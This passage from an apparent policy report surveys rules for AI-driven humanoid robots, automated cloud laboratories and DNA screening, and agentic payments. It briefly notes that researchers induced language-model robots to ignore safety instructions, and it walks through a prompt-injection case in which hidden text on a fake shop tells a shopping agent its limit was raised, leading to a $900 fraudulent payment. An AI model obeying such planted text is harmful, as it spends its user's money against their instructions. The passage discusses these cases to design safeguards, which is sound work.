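Humanoid robots at work mostly move things. Sellers reports that Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic boxes) at a GXO Logistics warehouse in Georgia. At Schaeffler's sites, it moved about 25,000 totes with roughly 98% accuracy, which would mean about 500 errors if accuracy was measured per tote. Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Sellers points out that each deployment covers one task in one controlled area.

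These employers use general-purpose machines for a single task. A safety engineer can assess a robot that carries totes from a shelf to a conveyor much like any other machine, whatever else its model could do. The lessons from older machines therefore apply as long as the job stays this narrow. The job may widen, because a humanoid that does only one task has to compete with cheaper equipment built for that task.

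Large deployments are still mostly plans. GXO and Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). The research firm Gartner, which Sellers quotes, expects fewer than 20 companies to put humanoids into production in factories or supply chains through 2028. Robots are also moving into theme parks, shops and other public venues, which Counterpoint found accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter (HumanoidMegaHub, *The global humanoid robot index*).

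Homes are much harder for robots. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. This is rapid progress, but a completion rate is little evidence of safety, because a robot can fold a towel badly without hurting anyone, and it could knock over a child and still finish making a bed.

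### Safety rules for robots at work

US employers must protect workers from recognized hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure them. They must also guard dangerous machinery and cut its power before anyone repairs it. No federal workplace standard deals specifically with robots, so inspectors rely on these general duties and on industry standards.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. It covers how to assess a robot's risks and reduce them through safe design, controls and stopping functions. One part is for the robot's maker and another is for the integrator that installs it. ISO 13482, for service robots, emphasizes reliable sensors and checking decisions against more than one kind of sensor. A similar check would have improved the original flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX,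 which relied on a single sensor.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Perlo and colleagues found that even recent updates don't deal with highly autonomous robots that can reason.

Robots that balance are also harder to stop safely. An engineer can usually make a fixed arm safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid without power falls over and could hit a nearby worker. In May 2025 ISO announced plans for a new standard for humanoids.

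### What EU machinery law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Makers must first try to design hazards out of a machine, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings. The control system must withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to make it dangerous. The machine must also identify its safety software and collect evidence of changes to it.

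Stricter rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy. They must not act outside their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at all times. The machines must also record how their safety software makes decisions and keep the data for a year.

The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those that learned only during training. Most machine-learning systems in use are of the second kind, so the narrower reading would exempt them.

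Makers can certify many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. Suppose a packing robot stops when a camera system recognizes a person nearby. That system needs outside assessment if it counts as self-evolving. A conventional light curtain, which stops the robot when someone breaks a beam, doesn't need outside assessment. Neither does the model that decides how to grip each package, unless it also performs a safety function.

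This gives makers a commercial reason to put safety functions in simple, separate equipment, as the FDA eventually demanded for the Therac-25. That arrangement is sensible for a packing robot behind a light curtain.

Keeping the safeguard separate is harder for a humanoid. The regulation normally requires a machine to cut power to its actuators once it has stopped, but also to be stable enough not to fall. It allows the power to stay on if the machine monitors that it remains stopped, and it allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements. A humanoid could therefore kneel before it switches off. But kneeling requires balance, which in Figure's design depends on a neural network. The emergency stop would then rely on the kind of software it is supposed to protect people from. An assessor could reasonably conclude that the balance network performs a safety function and needs outside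 assessment too.

### How machinery moved out of the AI Act's main rules

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a vision system for detecting people near a machine could once have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Its maker might have needed two assessments. Perlo and colleagues found this overlap confusing in 2025.

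The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law in force since 27 July 2026, largely removed the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly summary, they must cover areas including risk management, training data, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until AI standards for machinery exist, makers can use those written for the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

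The German workplace-safety body KAN says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that lawmakers introduced the machinery change at short notice and that it long remained contentious. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE claims in its statement *AI omnibus* (2026) that the change will save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, and that workers can die if it fails.

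The change doesn't obviously delay protection, because the same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for such products until August 2028 anyway. Whether it weakens protection depends on what the Commission writes. The EU has chosen to regulate how AI is used in machinery through specialists in that equipment. DIGITALEUROPE complains that medical devices still face both the AI Act and their own sector's rules.

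### Standards in China

Chinese companies built about 95% of the humanoid robots IDC counted for the first half of 2026, so China's standards could affect robots in many other countries. *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), a survey by the law firm Freshfields, reports that China adopted a national standards framework for AI in physical form in February 2026 but did not publish it. Buyers abroad therefore can't tell whether it limits a robot's force or requires a safe way to stop. A technical committee is working on standards for safety, ethics and data security, and the city of Hangzhou, an important technology centre, is developing a tiered classification system for these products.

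### Gaps in the existing rules

Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of AI in robots and vehicles into four groups. Physical risks include accidents and deliberate attacks. Informational risks include home robots that record people without consent. Economic risks include lost jobs and the concentration of wealth among robot owners. Social risks include bias, unclear responsibility and unhealthy attachment to machines. Existing rules are strongest on physical and informational risks. Perlo and colleagues found a significant lack of rules on job losses, inequality and attachment for conventional robots, automated vehicles and software agents.

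One paper comparing the United States, the EU and the UK shows that rules on physical harm from autonomous machines mainly concern cars and drones. It describes the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as a helpful precedent because the act makes a named company answer for how a car drives. This was relatively easy to arrange because the law already gave drivers duties that the company could take over, whereas no equivalent role exists for a home-care robot. The paper also describes AV STEP in the United States as promising, but NHTSA has since withdrawn it. It says the EU's Machinery Regulation covers a broader range of robots, but finds the requirement that people can always "correct" a machine unclear, because this could mean steering the robot in the moment or sending it an update later.

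The first gap Perlo and colleagues identify is in certification. A robot that can enter homes, shops and schools needs to be checked first, but it is often unclear which regulator should do it. They consider it unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories, which now test things such as materials and locks, to evaluate an autonomous robot. There are also few established tests of how safely such robots behave.

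Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory safety evaluation and certification before public use, with stricter requirements for riskier products. Makers would document how they trained the model and where the robot should operate, and governments could restrict the robot to those settings. Robots would carry recorders like those on aircraft, and a designated company would be legally responsible for each robot. Governments would also fund safety research and prepare to help displaced workers.

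The certification proposal depends on tests that mostly don't exist, which is also the main weakness of licensing frontier models. But injuries and near misses involving robots are easier to count than every possible harm from a chatbot. Perlo and colleagues note that because engineers can't test every situation, they increasingly demonstrate safety statistically, through repeated safe behaviour. However, each substantial update makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant.

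### Robots at work, at home and in the street

The timing of rules in medicine, transport and finance best fits the idea that regulators act where they already have authority. If that holds for robots, we should expect workplace regulators to extend machine-safety rules to robots controlled by AI models and to require independent interlocks. The employer controls where the robot works, what it does and who comes near it, so the employer can limit its speed, force and working area. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have induced robots driven by language models to ignore their safety instructions, which makes these limits more important. An interlock can still stop the motors in that case, because it is a separate circuit that takes no instructions from the model.

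Regulation will probably leave larger gaps in homes than in workplaces. Few households have a safety engineer or a fence around the robot, and the robot's task may change several times a day. In the United States, home robots would probably come under the same voluntary standards and recalls as robot vacuum cleaners. The gap should be smaller in Europe, where machinery law also covers many consumer products, though it excludes many household appliances. But the rule that a robot must stay within its "defined task and movement space" would restrict it very little if its maker defined the task as housework and the space as the home.

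Interlocks also protect people less when the task is open-ended. A force limit can prevent a robot from crushing a hand but not from giving a toddler a bottle of bleach. To prevent that, the model has to identify what the robot is holding and who is in front of it.

Several US states limit the weight and speed of small delivery robots in public spaces, but those limits would not determine how a humanoid robot should behave in a crowd.

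A government can regulate robots without setting rules for their physical safety. In July 2026 the United States banned new foreign-produced advanced robotic devices, according to Gartner's *First Take* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, based the ban on where robots are made, which doesn't determine whether they will injure someone. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that one aim was to secure critical supply chains, according to the German broadcaster DW.

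The prediction deserves only moderate confidence, since it is based on four industries that all ended up with rules. Robot makers could also prove it wrong by asking for rules themselves, as Google did in Nevada.

### When one update changes thousands of robots

Workplace rules mostly deal with one installation at a time, but a company can send the same AI model to robots at many sites. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the first factory workstation for robots from AgiBot, a Chinese maker, took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks. HumanoidMegaHub reports that one Amazon model already runs on 500 robots.

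Suppose an update causes a robot to drop one load in every 10,000. A factory that tested the update on 2,000 lifts would have an 82% chance of seeing no drops and would probably approve it. Yet 1,000 robots each making 500 lifts a day would together drop about 50 loads daily. Every site could have done a reasonable test and still missed the fault.

This is a strong argument for checking the model as well as the workplace. Interlocks help only if the update can't alter them and they cover the danger in question. A speed limit, for example, won't stop a robot from dropping a box.

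Existing law deals with such updates mainly after they cause harm. The Machinery Regulation requires logs of new safety software versions to be kept for five years, so an investigator can tell what software a robot was running. The EU's new Product Liability Directive can make the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective update within its control. Perlo and colleagues note that China has gone further for automated vehicles by regulating remote updates, because these can conceal defects or introduce bugs. NHTSA can use its operational authorizations to restrict what Zoox's robotaxis do, but no US agency has a similar arrangement for humanoids.

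A rule requiring companies to release updates in stages would fill much of this gap. If the company in the example first sent its update to ten robots, they would make 20,000 lifts in four days. They would drop only two boxes on average, with an 86% chance of dropping at least one. But the company would learn of the fault only if the sites reported drops even when nobody was hurt.

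## AI agents that run laboratory equipment

An AI model can do physical work without a humanoid robot. Many laboratories already have computer-controlled machines that measure out liquids, warm samples and read results, and a model can run experiments by sending instructions to these machines. Some of these laboratories sell their services over the internet, so a customer can decide what the machines make without visiting.

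### From a proposed experiment to a result

An AI agent that runs an automated laboratory first proposes an experiment, such as a set of mixtures to test. Other software turns the proposal into commands for each instrument. The machines prepare the mixtures and measure what happens, and the agent uses the measurements to choose the next experiment. This is a closed loop like an insulin controller's, although one cycle can take days instead of five minutes.

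In a cloud laboratory, robots and on-site staff carry out experiments that remote customers design in software. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026) found that these laboratories routinely accept samples from customers and return the products on request. The research organization RAND counted only 15 cloud laboratory organizations, in five countries, in 2025. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, warns that exaggerating the risk could alienate allies.

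In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described an early AI agent for chemistry called Coscientist. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to read instrument manuals, write code and control a robot that measured out liquids. Coscientist planned and ran two well-known types of chemical reaction, though people still moved the plates between instruments.

A much larger demonstration came from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a cloud laboratory in Boston. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes repeated trial and error as the bottleneck in much of life science. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, explain how they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's machines and set it to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein without living cells. Each round worked like this:

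1. GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions. A plate had 384 wells and tested 78 recipes four times each, alongside controls.
2. A validation program checked the layout, ingredients and volumes, and confirmed that the laboratory could physically run the plate.
3. Ginkgo's software converted the design into commands, and robotic arms and a track moved the plate between instruments.
4. The laboratory returned the amount of protein in each well. GPT-5 wrote notes on the results and designed the next plates.

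In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published figure of $698.

That saving was not due to GPT-5 alone. Staff loaded the ingredients and reworked some of them after GPT-5 flagged inconsistent results from identical reactions. Performance jumped after staff, partway through, improved two of the main materials and gave the model internet access and the paper describing the record to beat. The $422 figure comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, and the researchers compared it with another laboratory's published result. Even so, a general-purpose model chose nearly 30,000 recipes for real machines to test.

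The validation program is the most useful part of the project for a regulator to study. It allowed GPT-5 to vary only the listed ingredients within fixed volumes, so an open-ended model had a task nearly as narrow as an insulin controller's. If GPT-5 proposed an ingredient that wasn't on the list, a person had to decide whether to buy it. The program was meant to catch experiments that wouldn't work, but a laboratory could add safety limits to it.

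### What the existing rules cover

Laboratories already have many legal duties, but these mostly depend on what a laboratory handles, who pays for its research or who works there.

| What the rule attaches to | US example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous organisms and toxins | Select Agent regulations | A laboratory that holds none but could make one |
| Dangerous chemicals | Declarations of chemicals listed under the Chemical Weapons Convention | New compounds that aren't on the list |
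| Funded institutions | National Institutes of Health guidelines on genetic research | Privately funded laboratories |
| Workers | Workplace safety law | Harm that a product does elsewhere |
| DNA orders | Screening policy of November 2026 | Private buyers, and methods that don't need a DNA order |

These rules generally apply in the same way whether a person or an AI agent designed the experiment, which is partly an advantage because nobody has to amend them to cover agents. But Smith, Hanke and colleagues found no US framework that specifically addresses the risks of putting automated biology laboratories under remote computer control.

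Some argue that regulators should consider a laboratory's "latent capability", meaning what it could produce if someone took control of it. If a laboratory handles only harmless microbes for drug companies, its duties are based on those microbes, even if a hacker or a customer who lied could use its machines to make something far worse.

Regulation is even harder when the user and the laboratory are in different countries. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) repeats a warning that someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes cloud laboratories as a challenge for export controls on chemical and biological weapons. These controls mainly cover goods and technology that cross a border, but a remote customer can use a machine without importing it.

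### Screening DNA orders

The closest existing model for checking a laboratory's customers comes from companies that make DNA to order. They compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Companies began doing this voluntarily in the late 2000s. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard DNA synthesis as the main point for intercepting misuse, because that is where a digital design becomes physical material.

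On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a 2024 framework for screening synthetic DNA orders that had relied largely on suppliers' own declarations. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks it can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to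 five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This interlock should block a dangerous order from an AI agent as readily as one from a person.

The policy's largest gap is private buyers, whom suppliers may screen but don't have to. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes three American experts who broadly welcome the policy but see other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt worries about buyers who divide their purchases among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall points out that the new requirement doesn't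 cover synthesizers already in use. Drew Endy doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening to the private market. The Senate bill dates from January 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill, introduced in August, as still in committee. Both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then. In June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA companies, which would have to do the screening, also signed.

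The UK has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. Under it, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Berita Harian reported in August 2026 that the UK was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis (*Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi*).

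In December 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, with penalties of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027, so for now the United States has the strictest rule of the three, even though it covers only buyers with federal funding. American buyers make roughly 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, which gives foreign suppliers a reason to meet US standards. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* finds that adoption remains uneven and that some countries have no screening framework.

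### A trial with 153 novices

AI could make biological misuse easier by teaching people laboratory skills or by doing the laboratory work for them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested only the first possibility. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a working laboratory. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

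The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instructions. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either.

This result is only mildly reassuring. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or helped considerably.

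Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching than by reading. An agent that commands instruments doesn't depend on a novice's manual skills, so the trial is poor evidence of how much such an agent could help a novice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the effect of models connected to laboratory automation. The models tested are also more than a year old.

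Automation doesn't remove every obstacle. People interviewed by Smith, Hanke and colleagues in late 2025 said that commercial automated laboratories mostly ran standard, repeatable work for drug and biotechnology companies. Customers also had to adapt their experimental plans to each facility. The researchers think these laboratories had very little ability to make harmful agents at the time, though nobody had formally tested this. In the Ginkgo project, specialists built the whole workflow for GPT-5 and kept improving it.

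### A gate at the laboratory

A cloud laboratory controls access to its equipment and can refuse an order from a stranger. The first rules aimed at AI-run laboratories will probably require the facility to verify its customers and screen their orders, whether a person or an AI designed the experiment. DNA suppliers already do this, and stockbrokers must similarly check customers' orders before they reach the exchange.

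If the first rules again come from agencies that already have the authority to make them, the agencies that fund research are likely to lead. They could require grant recipients to use only laboratories that screen, much as they will soon do with DNA suppliers. The rule would not cover private customers until Congress acted.

Researchers have already proposed much of this. RAND suggested a consortium of cloud laboratories with shared standards for screening and customer checks. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* considers it feasible to review experimental plans when customers submit them. Smith, Hanke and colleagues would match the checks to each laboratory's latent capability:

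- A laboratory that can't make or modify organisms or genetic material would need no extra safeguards.
- A laboratory that could make only organisms harmless to healthy adults would verify identities and screen DNA sequences.
- A laboratory that could make a dangerous pathogen would also check customers against watchlists, screen whole experimental plans and test incoming samples. At the highest level, it would test everything it shipped and share warnings with other laboratories.

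A laboratory has more time than a broker to examine an order. Ginkgo planned to run each batch of reactions for 20 hours, so an hour's review by a specialist would barely slow the experiment.

A broker can block a $2 million order without knowing why the customer wants the shares, but a laboratory reviewer may need to know the purpose of the work, because the same technique may serve a vaccine or a weapon. Simple limits are better at preventing accidents than deliberate misuse, where each order can look ordinary, as with spoofing in financial markets. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* gives the example of faulty AI-written code that causes machines to load the wrong materials and produce something noxious, which people are less likely to notice at a remote site. A fixed list of forbidden combinations could stop some of these mistakes.

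Lists also can't include threats that nobody has seen before. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that a separate AI system examine each requested sequence and predict what it would do. This could catch designs that match nothing on a list. But the safeguard would then depend on another model that nobody can fully verify, so a laboratory should use it alongside simpler checks.

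### Whether to check the model as well

The case for checking the model is stronger for biology laboratories than for warehouse robots. A robot maker can withdraw a faulty update, and stock exchanges can cancel trades, but nobody can recall a disease once it is spreading. Such a disaster might also be so rare that regulators could learn little about the risk from years without one, and so costly that the threat of liability would do little to deter it.

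A customer refused by one laboratory can look for another with weaker checks or use equipment outside any regulated facility, but a safeguard in the AI model would apply wherever the agent sent its orders. The developer's systems may also process the whole conversation behind an order, including requests to other laboratories, while the laboratory receives only the order itself.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes work by the US and UK governments on tests for hazardous biological abilities in AI models. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) discusses an "if–then" approach from the US National Academies of watching for signs of new capabilities. For example, if tests showed that a model could adapt experiments to unfamiliar laboratories, its developer might have to restrict who could connect it to a laboratory.

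Checks on models also have gaps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a weakness in controls on access to AI. Bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but they would do little about models that people have already downloaded. A trained biologist may not need a model, but a laboratory can screen orders from any source.

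If a laboratory's screening misses one dangerous order in 20 and a model's safeguards miss one in five, only one in 100 gets past both, provided the two fail independently. If the customer uses an open-weight model with no safeguards, one in 20 gets through. A second check is worth having when a single failure could be catastrophic, but the laboratory's own check should come first because it doesn't depend on which model the customer chose. Smith, Hanke and colleagues also expect security to be far easier to build in now than to add once the laboratories can do more.

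## AI agents that can make payments

A card company can refuse a $900 payment because the customer set a $200 limit, without knowing the payment's purpose, whereas a laboratory may need to know why a customer wants an experiment. Limits that worked for trading programs should therefore also work well for general-purpose agents that spend money. Deciding who bears the loss when a bad payment gets through is harder, because that depends on what the customer allowed the agent to do.

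### From an instruction to a payment

In the simplest arrangement that PYMNTS, a payments news site, describes, a chatbot compares prices and fills a shopping cart, and the customer presses the button to buy. In more advanced ones, the customer sets a budget and the agent pays as soon as it finds something suitable. A purchase of the second kind works roughly like this:

1. The customer gives the agent a mandate, such as "buy a coffee machine that takes ground coffee, for no more than $200".
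2. A bank, card network or payment company issues a token, a substitute for the card number. It can restrict the token to one seller, a maximum amount and a short period.
3. The agent chooses a machine and sends the seller the token, often with a digital signature that identifies the agent.
4. The payment company checks the token's limits, and the bank approves or refuses the payment.
5. The companies keep a record of what the customer allowed and what the agent bought.

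The $200 limit can be in the agent's instructions, in the token or in both. It is much safer in the token. A fraudster may trick the agent into ignoring its instructions, but the agent can't raise the token's limit because another company enforces it. A limit in the token works like the pre-trade controls that could have stopped Knight Capital's router.

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds another check with two signed records, an "intent mandate" for the customer's instructions and a "cart mandate" for the purchase. They are meant to counter prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a web page or message to change what an agent does. If the cart no longer fits the signed instructions, the payment company has a reason to refuse the purchase. The signatures can't show whether the agent misunderstood a vague instruction.

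### The main schemes in late 2026

One purchase can use several of the four schemes below. Mastercard, for example, developed its record of the customer's intent with Google and designed it to work with AP2. Most of the details come from *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants with payment disputes.

| Scheme | How it controls or identifies a payment | Status |
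|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce and Trusted Agent Protocol | Card token, plus a signature that works for one merchant and a limited time | Rules for agent companies in Visa's October 2026 rulebook |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Card token for a registered agent, plus a tamper-resistant record of intent | Expanded in September 2026 |
| AP2 | Signed mandates for the instructions and the purchase | Still in development; Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body, in April 2026 |
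| Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe | Token that lets a merchant take payment without seeing the card details | Open source; Stripe was the first payment company to support it |

Chargeflow found that neither Visa nor Mastercard had created a separate process for disputes over agents' purchases.

Reliable adoption figures are scarce. In December 2025 Visa reported that its partners had completed hundreds of agent purchases in controlled pilots, a tiny number for a network that handles more than 200 billion payments a year. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were buying from participating merchants across Europe. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, at first only for adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Subscribers must approve each payment with a check such as Face ID, so the agent can't yet make payments on its own.

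Surveys suggest that many people want to keep the final step of a purchase for themselves. In a Boston Consulting Group survey, 81% of consumers expected to use AI when shopping, but only 42% would let it shop for them in at least one product category. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects shoppers to gain confidence in AI agents by using them.

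### A law for cash machines

The United States has already had to decide who pays when a machine moves someone's money by mistake. Its first cash machine opened in 1969, and banks soon began to handle wages and bills electronically. The law on cheques didn't settle who bore the loss if a thief used a customer's card and code. In 1974 Congress set up a commission to study electronic transfers, and in 1978 it passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

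The Electronic Fund Transfer Act mainly limited how much a customer could lose. It didn't require anyone to approve cash machines or their software. Under Regulation E (*12 C.F.R. Part 205*), which carries out the Act, a transfer is "unauthorized" if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains how much a customer can lose to unauthorized transfers after a card is lost or stolen. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss pays at most $50. One who waits longer can lose up to $500. If the customer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing one, the customer may also have to bear any transfers after that period that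 a prompt report would have prevented. The bank can't raise these limits for carelessness, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card.

Putting most of the loss on banks gave them a reason to prevent fraud. The security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in 2006 that British banks, which found it easier to blame their customers, spent more on security than American banks but still suffered more fraud. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive evidence at best, but it supports putting losses on the company best able to prevent them.

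### When the customer invited the agent in

The definition handles theft well, but it suits agents badly because it excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code. The exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, it applies even when the person exceeds the limits the consumer set. If a woman lends her brother a debit card to withdraw $40 and he withdraws $400, her bank does not have to reimburse her.

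The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers the question largely settled between a customer and a bank, because a customer who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally liable for the payments that party makes. Chargeflow treats the question as open because nobody has established whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under Regulation E. It found no guidance on the point from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency now responsible for the regulation.

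Goodwin has the stronger argument, at least on the wording, because the payment looks authorized whether the agent is a person or a tool. If the agent is a person, the customer gave it access, so the exclusion applies. If it is only a tool, the customer probably initiated the payment through it, and no other person did.

The customer's best reply is that a fraudster who took control of the agent was the person who initiated the payment. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* give this some support, because they treat a transfer as unauthorized when a fraudster tricks a consumer into sharing account details and then uses them to make the transfer. But an agent deceived by a fraudster makes the transfer itself, with access that the customer gave willingly.

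Credit cards come under a different law, which has a broader test of whether a payment was authorized. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that a payment is authorized if whoever initiated it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. However, credit card customers can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed.

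Businesses have less protection because neither consumer law covers most of their payments. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) cites Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs many business transfers. Under this article, a company can bear the loss from a transfer it never authorized if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

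### A wrong purchase and a fraudulent one

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a coffee machine that takes ground coffee and to spend no more than $200. The agent buys one for $180 that takes only capsules. It then looks for a replacement and visits a fake online shop, where hidden text states that the customer has raised the limit. The agent pays $900 for a machine that never arrives. The $200 limit is only in the agent's instructions, so nothing blocks the payment.

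The table gives the likely result if the same thing happened in each place, with the amounts in local currency.

| Payment | Wrong machine for 180 | Fraudulent sale for 900 |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Customer, unless the seller accepts a return | Customer under the 1978 Act, though network dispute rules may help |
| US credit card | Customer, unless she can reject the goods | Seller or card issuer, because nothing arrived |
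| EU card | Seller refunds her if she withdraws within 14 days | Bank, apart from up to €50, if the payment was outside her agreed consent; otherwise probably the customer |
| UK card | Seller refunds her if she cancels within 14 days | Bank, apart from up to £35, on the same condition; a credit card customer may also claim from the issuer |

A customer whose agent buys the wrong machine must mainly look to the seller for a remedy. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) discusses whether a bank might have to correct such a purchase, since Regulation E also covers an "incorrect" transfer. That seems unlikely, because the bank sent the right amount to the right shop. US law gives online shoppers no general right to cancel a purchase because they changed their minds, but EU and UK law usually does, so customers there can often undo an agent's mistake for the cost of return postage.

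Under EU and UK payment law, whether the $900 payment was authorized depends on whether the payer consented in the way she and her bank had agreed. If the bank had recorded the $200 limit as part of that consent, it could have blocked the payment. If the payment still went through, it was unauthorized, and the bank must normally refund it unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If she gave the agent general access and mentioned the limit only in a chat, the bank can argue that she consented and that it owes her no refund.

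For UK bank transfers, Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might borrow from the rules for people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Under those rules, the customer's bank refunds most victims up to £85,000 and recovers half from the bank that received the money. The customer's bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund. If these rules applied to a £900 transfer, the customer would get back at least £800, and each bank would pay half. But the rules were written for deceived people, and it is unclear whether they cover a customer when only the agent was deceived.

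The customer could also pursue the company that supplied the agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wanted AI providers to bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The losses would then fall on a company that could improve the software. For now, the customer's claim would depend largely on her contract with the provider, and the EU's new product liability rules don't cover purely financial losses. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that existing EU rules give little guidance on how customers, agent providers and sellers should share such losses.

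### Amazon v. Perplexity

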